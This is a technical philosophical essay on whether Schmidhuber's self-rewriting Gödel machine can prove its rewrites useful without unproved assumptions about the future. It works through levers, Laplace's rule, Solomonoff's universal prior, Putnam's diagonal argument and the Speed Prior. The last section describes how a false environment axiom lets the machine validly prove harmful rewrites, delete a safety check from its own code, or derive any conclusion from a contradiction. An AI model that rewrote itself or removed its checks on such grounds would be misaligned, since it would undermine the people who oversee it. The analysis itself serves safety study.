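Schmidhuber says that a builder can formalize all of these "prior assumptions", since otherwise nobody could write scientific papers about them. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that a machine could represent such assumptions, but it doesn't help the builder choose between them, because people have written papers about all of them.

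### How does a set of environments yield one comparison?

The utility function *u* is an average over possible futures, and the average depends on μ. If the axioms specify only that μ belongs to *M*, then *u* can take a different value for each member of *M* that gives a different expected reward, so "switching has higher expected reward" is not yet a definite claim.

There are two natural ways to make it definite. Let *u*_μ(1) be the expected utility of switching if μ is the true distribution, and *u*_μ(0) the expected utility of continuing. The builder can give each member of *M* a weight *w*(μ), which the machine updates on its observations, and compare the weighted averages:

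$$\sum_{\mu \in M} w(\mu)\,u_\mu(1) \;>\; \sum_{\mu \in M} w(\mu)\,u_\mu(0)$$

Or the builder can require that switching be better whichever member is the true one:

$$u_\mu(1) > u_\mu(0) \quad \text{for every } \mu \in M$$

Schmidhuber's paper contains examples of both. His sample theorem that an input pattern will probably appear within 15,597 steps covers every μ in *M*. His description of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, uses a weighted sum. The target theorem, as he writes it, is compatible with either, so the builder has to specify which one to use in the axioms.

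The claim that switching is better in every member of *M* needs no weights, and it implies the weighted claim for any choice of weights. But a single member in which switching is no better than continuing is enough to block the proof. If *M* contains all computable environments, then for every rewrite that changes the machine's outputs, it contains an environment that stops giving reward as soon as the outputs differ from those of the old code. The machine can therefore prove that such a rewrite is better in every member only if *M* excludes these environments, and excluding them is the builder's assumption about the future. With weights, the builder can make *M* as wide as they like, but the choice of *w* is then the assumption.

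Schmidhuber also allows a utility function that measures worst-case reward. This removes the need for weights but still depends on the choice of *M*, because the worst case is taken over *M*. If *M* includes a case in which the lever is dead, pressing it has a worst-case value of zero.

### What can the machine prove from 100 payments?

Suppose a lever has given one unit of reward on each of the machine's 100 presses, and 1,000 cycles remain. The present policy earns half a unit per cycle from another source, and A includes an axiom that it will continue to do so. *Switchprog* would replace all of *p* with a loop that presses the lever once per cycle until the machine's life ends, and the switch itself would lose no reward. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the searcher would find no other rewrite in the time left, so keeping the present policy is worth 500 units.

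The builder might have chosen an axiom on which each press has the same unknown chance θ of paying, independently of the others, with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The probability that press 101 pays, given that the first 100 did, is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{101}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{100}\,d\theta} = \frac{1/102}{1/101} = \frac{101}{102}$$

This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession. At present, every later press has the same expected payment of 101/102 units, so 1,000 presses are worth about 990 units. The machine can prove the strict target theorem, so it switches.

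Another builder might have chosen an axiom under which each press is an independent flip of a fair coin. The 100 payments then don't change the probability that the next press pays, and the expected value of 1,000 presses is 500 units. The strict theorem is false but the relaxed one is true, so only a machine that accepts "no worse" would switch.

A third possible axiom is that the lever gives a reward 100 times and then never again. Pressing is then worth 0, so the machine can prove that it should not switch.

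| Environment axiom | Probability of the 100 payments | Value of pressing | Value of continuing | Provable target theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant unknown chance | 1/101 | 990 | 500 | Strict and relaxed |
| Fair coin flips | 1/2¹⁰⁰ | 500 | 500 | Relaxed only |
| Pays 100 times, then never | 1 | 0 | 500 | Neither |

All three axioms are compatible with the record, and all three calculations are correct. We can't choose between the axioms by how well they fit the record, because the third fits best, having made the 100 payments certain. The coin axiom gave those payments a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A person who watched the lever would soon drop the coin axiom, but a machine with no other hypothesis in its axioms has nothing to replace it with.

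A builder could include all three hypotheses and use Bayes' rule to update their weights on the evidence. If each starts with a weight of one third, the update leaves about 99 per cent of the weight on the hypothesis that the lever has just stopped paying and about 1 per cent on the constant chance. Pressing is then worth about 10 units, so the machine keeps its present policy. Pressing is the better choice only if the constant chance starts with more than about 103 times the weight of the lever that stops at 100. The coin hypothesis doesn't affect this threshold, since both choices are worth 500 units if it is true.

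Most people would consider a ratio of 103 far too low, because they see no reason for a lever to stop after exactly 100 presses. This judgement comes from experience with levers, and it would change if they learned that the box behind this lever had held a roll of 100 coins. Under Solomonoff's universal prior, the ratio would depend on the lengths of programs.

A builder also can't avoid the choice by treating all possibilities as equally likely, because the result depends on which possibilities are counted. Before the first press, the constant-chance axiom gives every total number of payments from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. The coin axiom instead gives the same probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of payment and non-payment. Of the two, only the constant-chance axiom lets the machine learn from the record.

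Schmidhuber discusses an assumption related to the coin axiom when he answers critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that nobody can build a universal problem solver. He replies that these theorems concern a very special case, in which the problems are independent draws from a uniform distribution over a finite set. He is right that nobody has to believe the world is like that, but a builder who leaves this possibility out of *M*, or gives it little weight, is again making an assumption about the environment.

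### Do the axioms of probability supply a prior?

Schmidhuber answers doubts about proof in an uncertain world by appealing to the standard axioms of probability. He writes that the machine's theory of uncertainty must be rich enough to prove target theorems, but that this is "no fundamental problem" because the builder can insert those axioms.

In Andrei Kolmogorov's standard version, those axioms require that no probability be negative, that the probabilities of all possibilities sum to 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The constant chance, the fair coin and the lever that stops at 100 all satisfy them. The axioms imply that equal weights of one third become 99 per cent and 1 per cent after 100 payments, but not that the weights should have been equal to begin with.

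Schmidhuber doesn't claim otherwise. His answer also refers the reader to the environment axioms, and he says that the axioms for uncertainty allow proofs about the future "in conjunction with" the hardware and environment axioms. His comparison with human researchers, who prove theorems about learning in random environments, is weaker. Such a proof typically assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and shows that a method will then do well. A mathematician can publish that conditional result, but a Gödel machine needs an unconditional one, because *check()* accepts only the bare comparison between switching and continuing. To derive that comparison by modus ponens, the machine needs the condition as a line in its proof, and no observation provides it.

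A prior might instead be read as only a record of how confident the builder is in each possibility, not as a claim about the lever. No sequence of payments could then show the prior to be false, and the proof that pressing has the higher expected reward given these weights would be secure. That proof gives anyone who shares the weights a reason to rewrite, but it establishes only what follows from them. If the lever never pays, a machine that has proved the theorem will still earn nothing from pressing it.

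### Do speed-ups escape the problem?

Pure speed-ups, like the faster subroutine, are the best candidates for rewrites that need no assumption about the future. A machine at a lever needs an environment axiom to connect saved time to reward, but the connection is much simpler in some tasks. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine receives a map of points joined by lines of various lengths and has until step *T* to find a short round trip through all the points. It receives no other inputs, and its only reward comes at *T* and equals 1 divided by the length of the best route found by then. A search that tests the same routes in the same order at twice the speed will have found a route at least as short by the end. The machine can prove the relaxed target theorem from this without comparing levers.

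This is a strong case, but two assumptions about the future remain. One is that the reward at *T* will match the length of the route. An axiom can specify how much a given input counts, but whether that input arrives depends on whatever measures the route and sends the signal.

The other assumption about the future is in the hardware axioms. The axiom about the address of the next instruction, for example, covers every step of the machine's life. Schmidhuber describes the hardware as an abstract model, such as a Turing machine, and the axiom is true of that model by definition. But the machine that earns the reward is physical, and its chips might not follow the model tomorrow. Engineers believe they will because chips of this kind have done so before, which is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

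The machine can check its hardware only as it checks the lever. Suppose its records show a trillion operations without an error. If every operation has the same unknown chance of error, and the prior over that chance is uniform, then the chance of an error in the next operation is about one in a trillion. But a chip that wears out after exactly a trillion operations would have left the same records. Treating the hardware as probabilistic, as Schmidhuber suggests, avoids the false claim that chips never fail, but the machine then needs an axiom about how likely they are to fail in the future.

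By everyday standards, this assumption is much safer than one about an unfamiliar lever. Anyone who uses a computer makes it, and the machine could not run its proof searcher if the assumption were badly wrong. The objection is therefore right that some speed-ups assume far less than other rewrites do, but even those speed-ups assume something about the future.

Justifying even a rewrite that preserves every output and its timing requires an assumption about the world. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), a mathematical analysis of agents that can change themselves, states this assumption explicitly and calls it "modification independence". It means that the probability of the agent's next observation depends on its earlier actions and observations, but not on how it has modified itself. The paper, which mentions the Gödel machine's speed-ups as examples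 of beneficial changes, describes the assumption as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It refers readers to Orseau and Ring (2012) for a model in which the environment can change the agent. Schmidhuber makes a similar assumption when he lets the environment react to the machine's outputs. The assumption would fail if, for example, an owner inspected the code each night and unplugged any machine that had altered it, because two programs with identical outputs would then earn very different rewards.

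### Can a machine with complete self-knowledge do without the assumption?

Knowing more about its own code would not give a machine the missing premise. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) construct a program that can recover its entire source code. They use Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938), which implies that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Their program reads its source, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. They prove that a finite series of such modifications can lead to any source code.

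Zhang and colleagues turn this program into a Gödel machine by replacing two of its parts. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline hasn't passed, and the new modifier is Schmidhuber's proof search. They then prove that the resulting program and a Gödel machine with the same axioms make the same rewrites in the same order. But to do this, they have to add the axiom system A and the utility function *u* as "externally supplied parameters". A includes the environment axioms, which the construction does not generate.

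Zhang and colleagues also carry over Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, provided that A is consistent. They write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". But a true comparison requires soundness here too. A system with the constant-chance axiom and a system with the axiom that the lever stops at 100 can both be consistent, even though they give opposite answers about the same lever.

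The paper also proves a limit on foresight that is distinct from Hume's problem, though the two could be confused. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible successor program whether it meets a given standard of performance. The proof assumes a fixed rule that assigns each program its expected performance, so the limit holds even when there is no doubt about how the world rewards each kind of behaviour. Even a machine that could answer every question about programs would still need to know what reward the lever will give.

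Self-simulation has the same problem. To simulate its next 1,000 cycles, the program needs the inputs for those cycles, which the environment hasn't sent yet. The equivalence proof avoids this problem by giving both machines the same stream of inputs. A program with complete access to its own code can compute what it would do in either case, whether press 101 pays or not, but it can't compute from that code whether the press will pay.

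## Can a universal prior serve as the environment axiom?

A builder who doesn't know which environment the machine will face could include every environment that a program can generate and weight them by a general rule. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a rule in 1964, and some of its advocates believe it may solve Hume's problem. If they are right, the same environment axiom would work for any world, and the builder would not have to guess anything about levers.

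### Weights from program lengths

Solomonoff's rule gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed computer, called the reference machine, print *x*. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the record itself, so the record's complexity is about a million bits.

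For an environment that may be random, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in μ. A fair coin has a low *K*(μ), even though the records it produces are complex. The universal prior, ξ, is a weighted sum over environments ν:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here ν(*x*) is the probability that environment ν produces a sequence starting with *x*. Each extra bit in a program halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit program. The ratio of 103 that determined whether to keep pressing the lever corresponds to a difference of just under seven bits.

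Another way to construct such a prior is to feed the reference machine random bits and take the probability that its output starts with *x*. A given program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*l*), so short programs carry the most weight. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) presents a theorem that the two constructions yield the same family of priors. Strictly, the family also covers programs that may stop producing output, which matters below.

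Hutter's AIXI combines this prior with the pursuit of reward. It considers every computable way in which the environment might respond to its actions, weights each by program length, updates the weights on its inputs and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. A builder could write the same weights into A. In the weighted comparison of switching with continuing, each environment ν would then have, after a history *h*, the weight

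$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with program lengths supplying the starting weights.

### What the error bound promises

The main argument for the universal prior is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose the inputs are single bits and some computable μ generates them. At each step, we compare the probability that ξ gives to a 1 with the true probability, and square the difference. The expected total of these squares, over an unlimited number of steps, satisfies

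$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\left[\big(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where *x*_{<*t*} is the sequence of bits before step *t*.

The proof starts from the sum that defines ξ. The true environment μ is one of its terms, so ξ(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*(μ)) times μ(*x*) for every *x*. Let a forecaster's penalty at each step be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On a sequence of any length, the total penalty for ξ is at most *K*(μ) bits more than the total for a forecaster who knew μ. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected extra penalty at each step, measured in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference. Multiplying *K*(μ) by ln 2 converts it to natural logarithms, and dividing by two gives the bound.

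Since the total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero with probability 1. The builder doesn't need to know μ for this to happen. If *K*(μ) is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. A machine that receives a million bits in such an environment will therefore predict nearly all of them about as well as anyone could.

If the machine receives only 1,000 bits, the bound guarantees almost nothing. A forecaster who knows nothing and always gives a probability of one half is never off by more than 0.5, so their squared errors add up to at most 250. The bound is lower than this forecaster's maximum total only after about 1,386 steps. It also doesn't limit when the errors occur, so a long run of good predictions doesn't show that the bad ones are over.

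A Gödel machine has another difficulty, because the theorem bounds prediction error only on the inputs that arrive. To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem that compares the utilities of two courses of action, and it will take only one of them. A machine that has never tried an action may predict everything it sees almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what that action would bring, so the bound doesn't carry over to the comparison of utilities.

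### Rathmanner and Hutter's defence

Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter make the philosophical case for the prior in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They present it as a compromise between Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and a principle they trace to Epicurus, that we should keep every explanation that fits the observations. The universal prior gives every computable environment some weight and gives more to those with short programs. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as observations come in. In their view, this arguably solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

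A universal prior is an attractive answer to Hume because nobody has to assume that nature is uniform. The prior includes worlds where bread stops nourishing people tomorrow. It gives them less weight because a program for such a world must also specify the change and its date.

But the error bound doesn't show that simple worlds are more likely. Sterkenburg points out that the prior succeeds because it gives some weight to every environment in the class, and he doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to this explanation. The proof above supports him, since replacing 2^(−*K*(μ)) with any other positive weight *w*(μ) gives a bound of ½ ln(1/*w*(μ)) by the same steps. A prior that favoured complicated worlds would have a small bound in the ones it favoured. The theorem guarantees quick learning in whichever environments the builder thought likely, so the builder can't use it to decide which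 environments are likely.

### Is the environment computable?

The bound assumes that a program could compute μ. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this with the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. They conclude that the computable distributions include essentially any natural environment we can conceive of. But the original thesis is about procedures, so we need a further claim about physics to conclude that nature is computable. Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to evaluate. He quotes a remark by the statistician Mark Schervish, who suggested that the limits on what statisticians can compute may not apply to nature.

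The assumption that the environment is computable is also odd in this setting. No program can compute the universal prior, as explained below, so a world containing a device that used it exactly would contain something incomputable. A second such device observing the first could not rely on the assumption.

For a machine with a finite lifetime, however, assuming that the environment is computable excludes nothing. The machine will receive only finitely many bits, and some program prints exactly those bits because it contains them as a list. If the machine receives *n* bits and no shorter program prints them, *K*(μ) is about *n* and the bound is about 0.35*n*. This is worse than the 0.25*n* guaranteed by always predicting one half. The universal prior therefore helps such a machine only if its environment has a program much shorter than the input the machine receives over its lifetime. The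 builder needs this assumption, which is stronger than computability, to be true.

### Which reference machine?

How short a program is depends on the computer that runs it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why this matters with the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Our records therefore support "all emeralds are green" no better than "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2100.

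The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is more complicated than "green", because which definition needs a date depends on the words a language starts with. Suppose a community grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which means blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. They would define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise.

Reference machines can differ in the same way. On one machine, the program for "always green" might take 20 bits and the program for "always grue" 60 bits. On another machine, with different basic instructions, the lengths could be reversed. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every observation before 2100, so observing emeralds before then doesn't change the ratio of their weights. At the end of 2099, a forecaster using the first machine would still favour green over grue by about a trillion to one, and a forecaster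 using the second would favour grue by as much.

One answer from advocates of the prior cites the invariance theorem, which guarantees that complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. But the constant can be large. If a change of reference machine adds 10,000 bits to the 1,000-bit environment, the error bound rises from about 347 to about 3,812, and it takes over 15,000 steps to improve on a forecaster that always assigns probability one half. Sterkenburg adds that for any sequence, one can choose two machines that make its complexities differ by as much as one likes.

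A related answer is that the difference between universal priors disappears with enough data. Each universal prior gives probability 1 to its predictions merging with those of any other. The first emerald of 2100, for example, would settle the dispute about grue. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never merge. A Gödel machine also can't always wait for the data. If it proves in 2099 that it should rewrite itself to bet everything on blue emeralds, the evidence will come too late to prevent the rewrite.

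Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using a "natural" reference machine, one that has a short interpreter on some machine everyone has agreed on. But someone has to choose the agreed machine, and the speakers of "grue" would choose differently from us. Our vocabulary has served people well for thousands of years, but so far theirs has too, and Hume would ask why past service is a reason to trust either vocabulary in 2100.

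### Incomputable weights

No program can compute *K* for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity above a million. This program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print.

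The universal prior is incomputable too, although we can approach its value for a given string from below. We run more and more programs for longer and longer, and whenever another one prints the string, we add its weight. But we never know how much weight is still to come, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the string on the next step or run forever without printing anything.

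This rules out running the prior as a prediction method, but it doesn't obviously rule it out as an axiom. Mathematicians often prove things about incomputable quantities, and a Gödel machine could prove that one weighted sum is larger than another without calculating either. The difficulty is in proving upper bounds. The machine can show that the prior gives a string at least a certain weight by exhibiting programs that print the string, but to show that the weight is at most some amount, it has to prove that enough of the silent programs will never print it.

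Some such proofs exist, but the argument about *K* also limits what A can prove. If A is sound and takes 10,000 bits to describe, it can't prove that any particular string has complexity above a million bits, because a much shorter program could search A's theorems for such a proof and print the string. Gregory Chaitin discovered this limit in the 1970s. A machine with the universal prior in its axioms may therefore be unable to prove some true comparisons between switching and continuing.

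### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more cautious defence makes no claim about nature. The penalty argument compared ξ with a forecaster who knew μ, but it also works for any rival whose predictions a program can compute. On every sequence, computable or not, the total penalty for ξ exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. So even if nature is incomputable, ξ does nearly as well as any method people could actually use. Sterkenburg considers this defence more promising, but he objects that people could not actually use ξ itself.

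Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 that this is unavoidable. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam said that an ideal method should eventually detect any computable pattern and should itself be computable. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

The proof constructs a sequence that a given method predicts badly. At each step, if the method gives a probability above one half to a 1, the next bit is 0. Otherwise the next bit is 1. The method is computable, so the sequence is too, but the method never gives a probability above one half to the bit that comes.

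Laplace's rule, which follows from the constant-chance axiom, makes a simple victim. After *n* bits, of which *k* were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2):

| Step | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

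The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never detects it because it uses only the counts of 0s and 1s. We could build a better method that also checks for alternation, but the same construction would produce a different sequence on which that method fails.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they don't follow a fixed formula. They accept the first proposed theory that fits the data and drop it when it fails. Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this only moves the problem to whoever proposes the theories. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also including some that aren't proper hypotheses, so a scientist who is sure to hear of every computable hypothesis has an incomputable source of ideas. A Gödel machine on computable hardware has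 no such source. An opponent with its code and enough computing power could run a copy and do the opposite of whatever it predicted.

The mathematician Leonid Levin's version of the universal prior seems to solve the problem. Levin enlarged the class of priors to include every prior whose values a program can approach from below, even if the program can never tell how close it is. The enlarged class has a universal member, ξ, so this time ξ belongs to the class of priors it matches.

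Sterkenburg shows where this fails. A learner needs the probability of the next bit given the earlier ones, which is a ratio of two values of ξ. We can approach both values from below, but as they rise, their ratio may go up or down. If we could approach the ratio itself from below, Putnam's construction would work again. We would feed the method 1s until its probability for another 1 visibly passed one half, insert a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so ξ should learn it, yet ξ would give every inserted 0 a probability below one half. We therefore can't approach the predictions from below. We can only compute estimates that converge to them, without knowing how close we are at any point. Counting every method of this weaker kind as usable doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's original argument shows that this class has no universal member.

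A machine that has to act can't wait forever for its estimates to settle, so it needs a rule for when to stop waiting. It can only follow a computable rule, which makes its predictions computable, so they fail on some computable sequence.

### A dilemma about approximations

Solomonoff thought the incomputable prior could be a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate, for example by limiting how long each program may run. But relying on approximations conflicts with the usual answer to the problem of reference machines, which is that universal priors on different machines tend to agree in the long run because each gives some weight to every computable environment. A computable approximation can't give weight to all of them, since Putnam's argument provides a computable sequence to which it gives probability zero. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability,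 and the two may then disagree forever, even with the same data.

Sterkenburg describes the resulting dilemma, in which an advocate can appeal to convergence to excuse the choice of universal machine, or to approximation to excuse incomputability, but not to both. An advocate could reply that the approximations are only a tool for estimating what the ideal prior implies. But if everything the machine does follows from the approximation, it is hard to see what would make the ideal prior the machine's own. The reply is a little better for a Gödel machine, because its axioms can refer to the ideal prior, but the machine still acts only on what it can prove about that prior in the time it has, and its proof search is computable.

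In his March 2026 paper, Sterkenburg also doubts that the gold standard is useful as practical advice. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior on some reference machine with some limit on running time, so telling people to approximate the prior rules out no computable method. If proponents recommended a particular machine or limit, he argues, their reasons would look much like reasons for a particular assumption about the data. He concludes that every computable learning method has restrictive assumptions, which suit some situations and not others, and that researchers would do better to work out what theirs are. He sees the prior as where a Bayesian analysis makes these assumptions visible, which fits the view that any justification for induction is conditional on them.

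### The Speed Prior

Schmidhuber's own alternative, the Speed Prior, avoids incomputability by weighting programs by running time as well as length. It can be described as a search in phases, like the Gödel machine's initial proof search. In phase *i*, every program of *l* bits runs for up to 2^(*i*−*l*) steps. A program contributes to a string's probability only in phases where it has time to print the string, and each phase has half the weight of the one before. A program that needs twice as many steps misses one more phase and contributes half as much. If two programs of equal length print the same string, one in a thousand steps and the other in a million, the slower one contributes about a thousandth as much.

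Slow programs contribute so little probability that it's safe to stop looking for them. After phase *i*, all the remaining phases together can add at most 2^(−*i*) to the probability of any string, so someone who wants ten decimal places can stop after about 35 phases. The universal prior has no such limit on what programs that have not yet produced output may still add. The limit is an advantage for a Gödel machine, which can use it to prove upper as well as lower bounds on probabilities, at least for the strings it has time to examine.

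The drawback is an extra assumption that the machine's inputs take little computation to generate. An environment with a short program that takes a very long time to produce each input, such as a detailed simulation of turbulent air, gets very little weight. Our world may satisfy this assumption, but no record of inputs could prove that it does.

The Speed Prior still depends on a reference machine, and Putnam's argument applies to it because it is computable. The obvious way to compute the sequence that defeats it is slow, because each bit requires first computing the prior's prediction. Schmidhuber could fairly say that the Speed Prior assigns low probability to such worlds. But he would then be assuming that the world is quick to compute, and the builder would have to put that assumption into A.

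### No free lunch

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three bits. If all eight are equally likely, each new bit is a 1 half the time, whatever came before. Any rule for guessing the next bit, including "expect the opposite of what usually happened", is therefore right half the time on average.

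Schmidhuber answers critics who cite these theorems by saying that a uniform distribution is a very special case. This is a convincing answer to the averaging argument, because a critic has no more right to assume uniformly random bits than Schmidhuber has to assume something else. The universal prior also predicts well if the bits are uniformly random. A fair coin has a short program, so ξ soon gives each bit a probability of about one half, and no predictor can do better.

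But Putnam's argument reaches a similar conclusion without averaging over anything. For each computable method, it constructs a sequence on which that method fails but another computable method, which simply computes the sequence, succeeds completely. The critic only has to believe that this sequence is possible, not that all sequences are equally likely. Sterkenburg accepts that there may be free lunches if we set a weak enough standard of success, but no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Schmidhuber can still say that the sequences that would defeat his machine are unlikely to come up, and he may well be right, but rejecting the uniform distribution doesn't establish that judgement about the world.

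### A broader assumption

The universal prior would still be much better than most environment axioms a builder might write. Unlike a machine whose only hypothesis is a fair coin, a machine with the universal prior gives weight to the fair coin, to a constant unknown chance, to alternating bits and to every other pattern that a program can generate. If the builder's favourite hypothesis is wrong, the evidence can shift weight to the others.

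The breadth of the universal prior makes proofs harder. With a narrow axiom, the machine may need only a few lines of arithmetic to compare switching with continuing. With the universal prior, it has to show that the environments in which a rewrite helps outweigh all those in which it doesn't, including many whose programs it can't fully analyse. A builder might compromise by using the Speed Prior, or a long but finite list of hypotheses, and accept that the machine will miss some patterns.

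Whichever of these the builder chooses, A still contains a premise about the future that the machine hasn't proved. With the universal prior, the premise is roughly that the environment has a program, written in the chosen reference machine's language, that is short compared with the number of inputs the Gödel machine will receive in its lifetime. This is much easier to believe than the premise that a certain lever will give a reward on every press, and it would be true in many more worlds.

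## What goes wrong when the axioms are false or too weak?

Any assumption a builder makes about the environment may be false or too weak to imply much. If it is false, the machine can have a valid proof that justifies a harmful rewrite, and contrary evidence can then make things worse. If it is too weak, the machine may never be able to change its behaviour.

### A valid proof of a bad rewrite

Suppose the lever has produced a reward on each of 100 presses and has just jammed permanently, but the builder's axiom is that every press produces one unit of reward. The machine has 1,000 cycles left and gets half a unit per cycle from another source. From this axiom, it can prove that a loop that presses the lever once per cycle will get 1,000 units instead of 500, so it replaces all its software with the loop and gets no reward in its remaining cycles.

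At the moment of the switch, no observation contradicts the axiom. The Global Optimality Theorem assumes only that A is consistent, which it is, but the theorem's conclusion is false for this lever, because waiting was worth 500 units and switching none. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, make a stronger assumption, soundness, for a very similar design. Their agent takes a default action unless it receives a proof, in a formal theory T, that another action is at least as good. They conclude that the agent does at least as well as the default "as long as we believe that the theorems of T are actually true".

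Consistency is nearly enough to guarantee that A is right about the machine's own computations, but not that it is right about the lever. Suppose the hardware axioms are true, and A proves that a subroutine takes 64 steps on certain data when it really takes 70. A can also prove that it takes 70, by working through the steps one at a time, so A is inconsistent. If A is consistent, it therefore can't be wrong about anything that a finite calculation from its true axioms would settle. No such calculation settles what the lever will do on press 101, so a false axiom about the lever contradicts nothing until the press happens. Schmidhuber doesn't draw this distinction, but it follows from his definitions.

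A false axiom can also lead the machine to remove a check that would protect it from the error. A more careful loop would check for a reward after each press and return to the other source after a miss. With the jammed lever, it would waste one cycle and then earn 499.5 units. But from the false axiom that every press earns a reward, the machine can prove that the check never changes anything, so the loop without it is at least as good, and strictly better if the check slows down the pressing. If the machine had installed the careful loop earlier and kept its proof searcher, it could now prove that it should delete the check.

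The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about speed-ups in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, a 2004 message to a mailing list. He imagined a Gödel machine whose initial program keeps pressing a button that gives the machine a painful electric shock. Doubling the program's speed doubles the number of shocks. To prove that a faster program is better, the machine must assume that the program works, and Yudkowsky pointed out that this assumption is good knowledge only if the program does work.

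### When an observation contradicts an axiom

A machine that has deleted its proof searcher can conclude nothing from the jammed lever. If it has kept the searcher, the first miss creates a different danger. A proof technique can now put these lines into the proof:

1. If the machine presses the lever, a payment arrives on the next step (from *get-axiom*).
2. The machine pressed the lever at step 6,000,000 (from *state2theorem*).
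3. A payment arrived at step 6,000,001 (from lines 1 and 2).
4. No payment arrived at step 6,000,001 (from *state2theorem*).

The machine can prove any statement from this contradiction in two steps. Let P be "a payment arrived at step 6,000,001" and let Q be any statement. Line 3 gives P, so "P or Q" follows. Line 4 rules out P, which leaves Q. Q could be the target theorem for a *switchprog* that overwrites the machine's software with zeros. *Check()* tests only whether the last line has the right form and whether there is enough time, so it would start the *switchprog*.

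Schmidhuber writes that his instructions make it "impossible to insert an incorrect theorem" into the proof, but this is true only if the axioms are correct. His precautions in *state2theorem* prevent contradictions that come from reading memory while it changes. They don't prevent errors that come from a false axiom, which can occur even when the machine reads its input correctly.

The order of the proof search makes a harmful rewrite more likely. The initial searcher gives more time to shorter proof techniques. An ordinary proof that a rewrite is useful has to work out what *switchprog* does and how the rest of the machine's life will go, but a technique that uses the contradiction can be short because it skips both. After the miss, the machine may well find a proof from the contradiction first and run whatever program the technique put in *switchprog*. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss this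 case, but Fallenstein and Soares mention in passing that an inconsistent Gödel machine "might verify any policy" if it comes across a proof that uses the inconsistency.

A builder could limit the damage by choosing different rules of inference. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that he considered this desirable for safety, and that people seem to reason this way too. For example, 2 + 2 = 5 doesn't seem to imply that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. However, a paraconsistent logic has to give up at least one of the steps from P and "not P" to Q, and ordinary proofs use those steps too. It also doesn't settle whether the machine should drop the axiom or the observation. As long as the axiom stays in A, the machine can still use it to prove that the next press will pay.

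### Predictions that a miss can't contradict

Schmidhuber suggests avoiding such contradictions by using probabilities. He writes that predictions with a probability below 1 "do not necessarily cause contradictions" when the observations don't match them. This is correct, since a machine whose axioms give a lever a 99 per cent chance of paying can record a miss without contradiction.

But avoiding a contradiction isn't the same as learning from the miss. Suppose the new axiom is that each press pays with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that the lever pays 100 times and then misses 50 times in a row. According to the axiom, the probability of 50 consecutive misses is

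$$0.01^{50} = 10^{-100}$$

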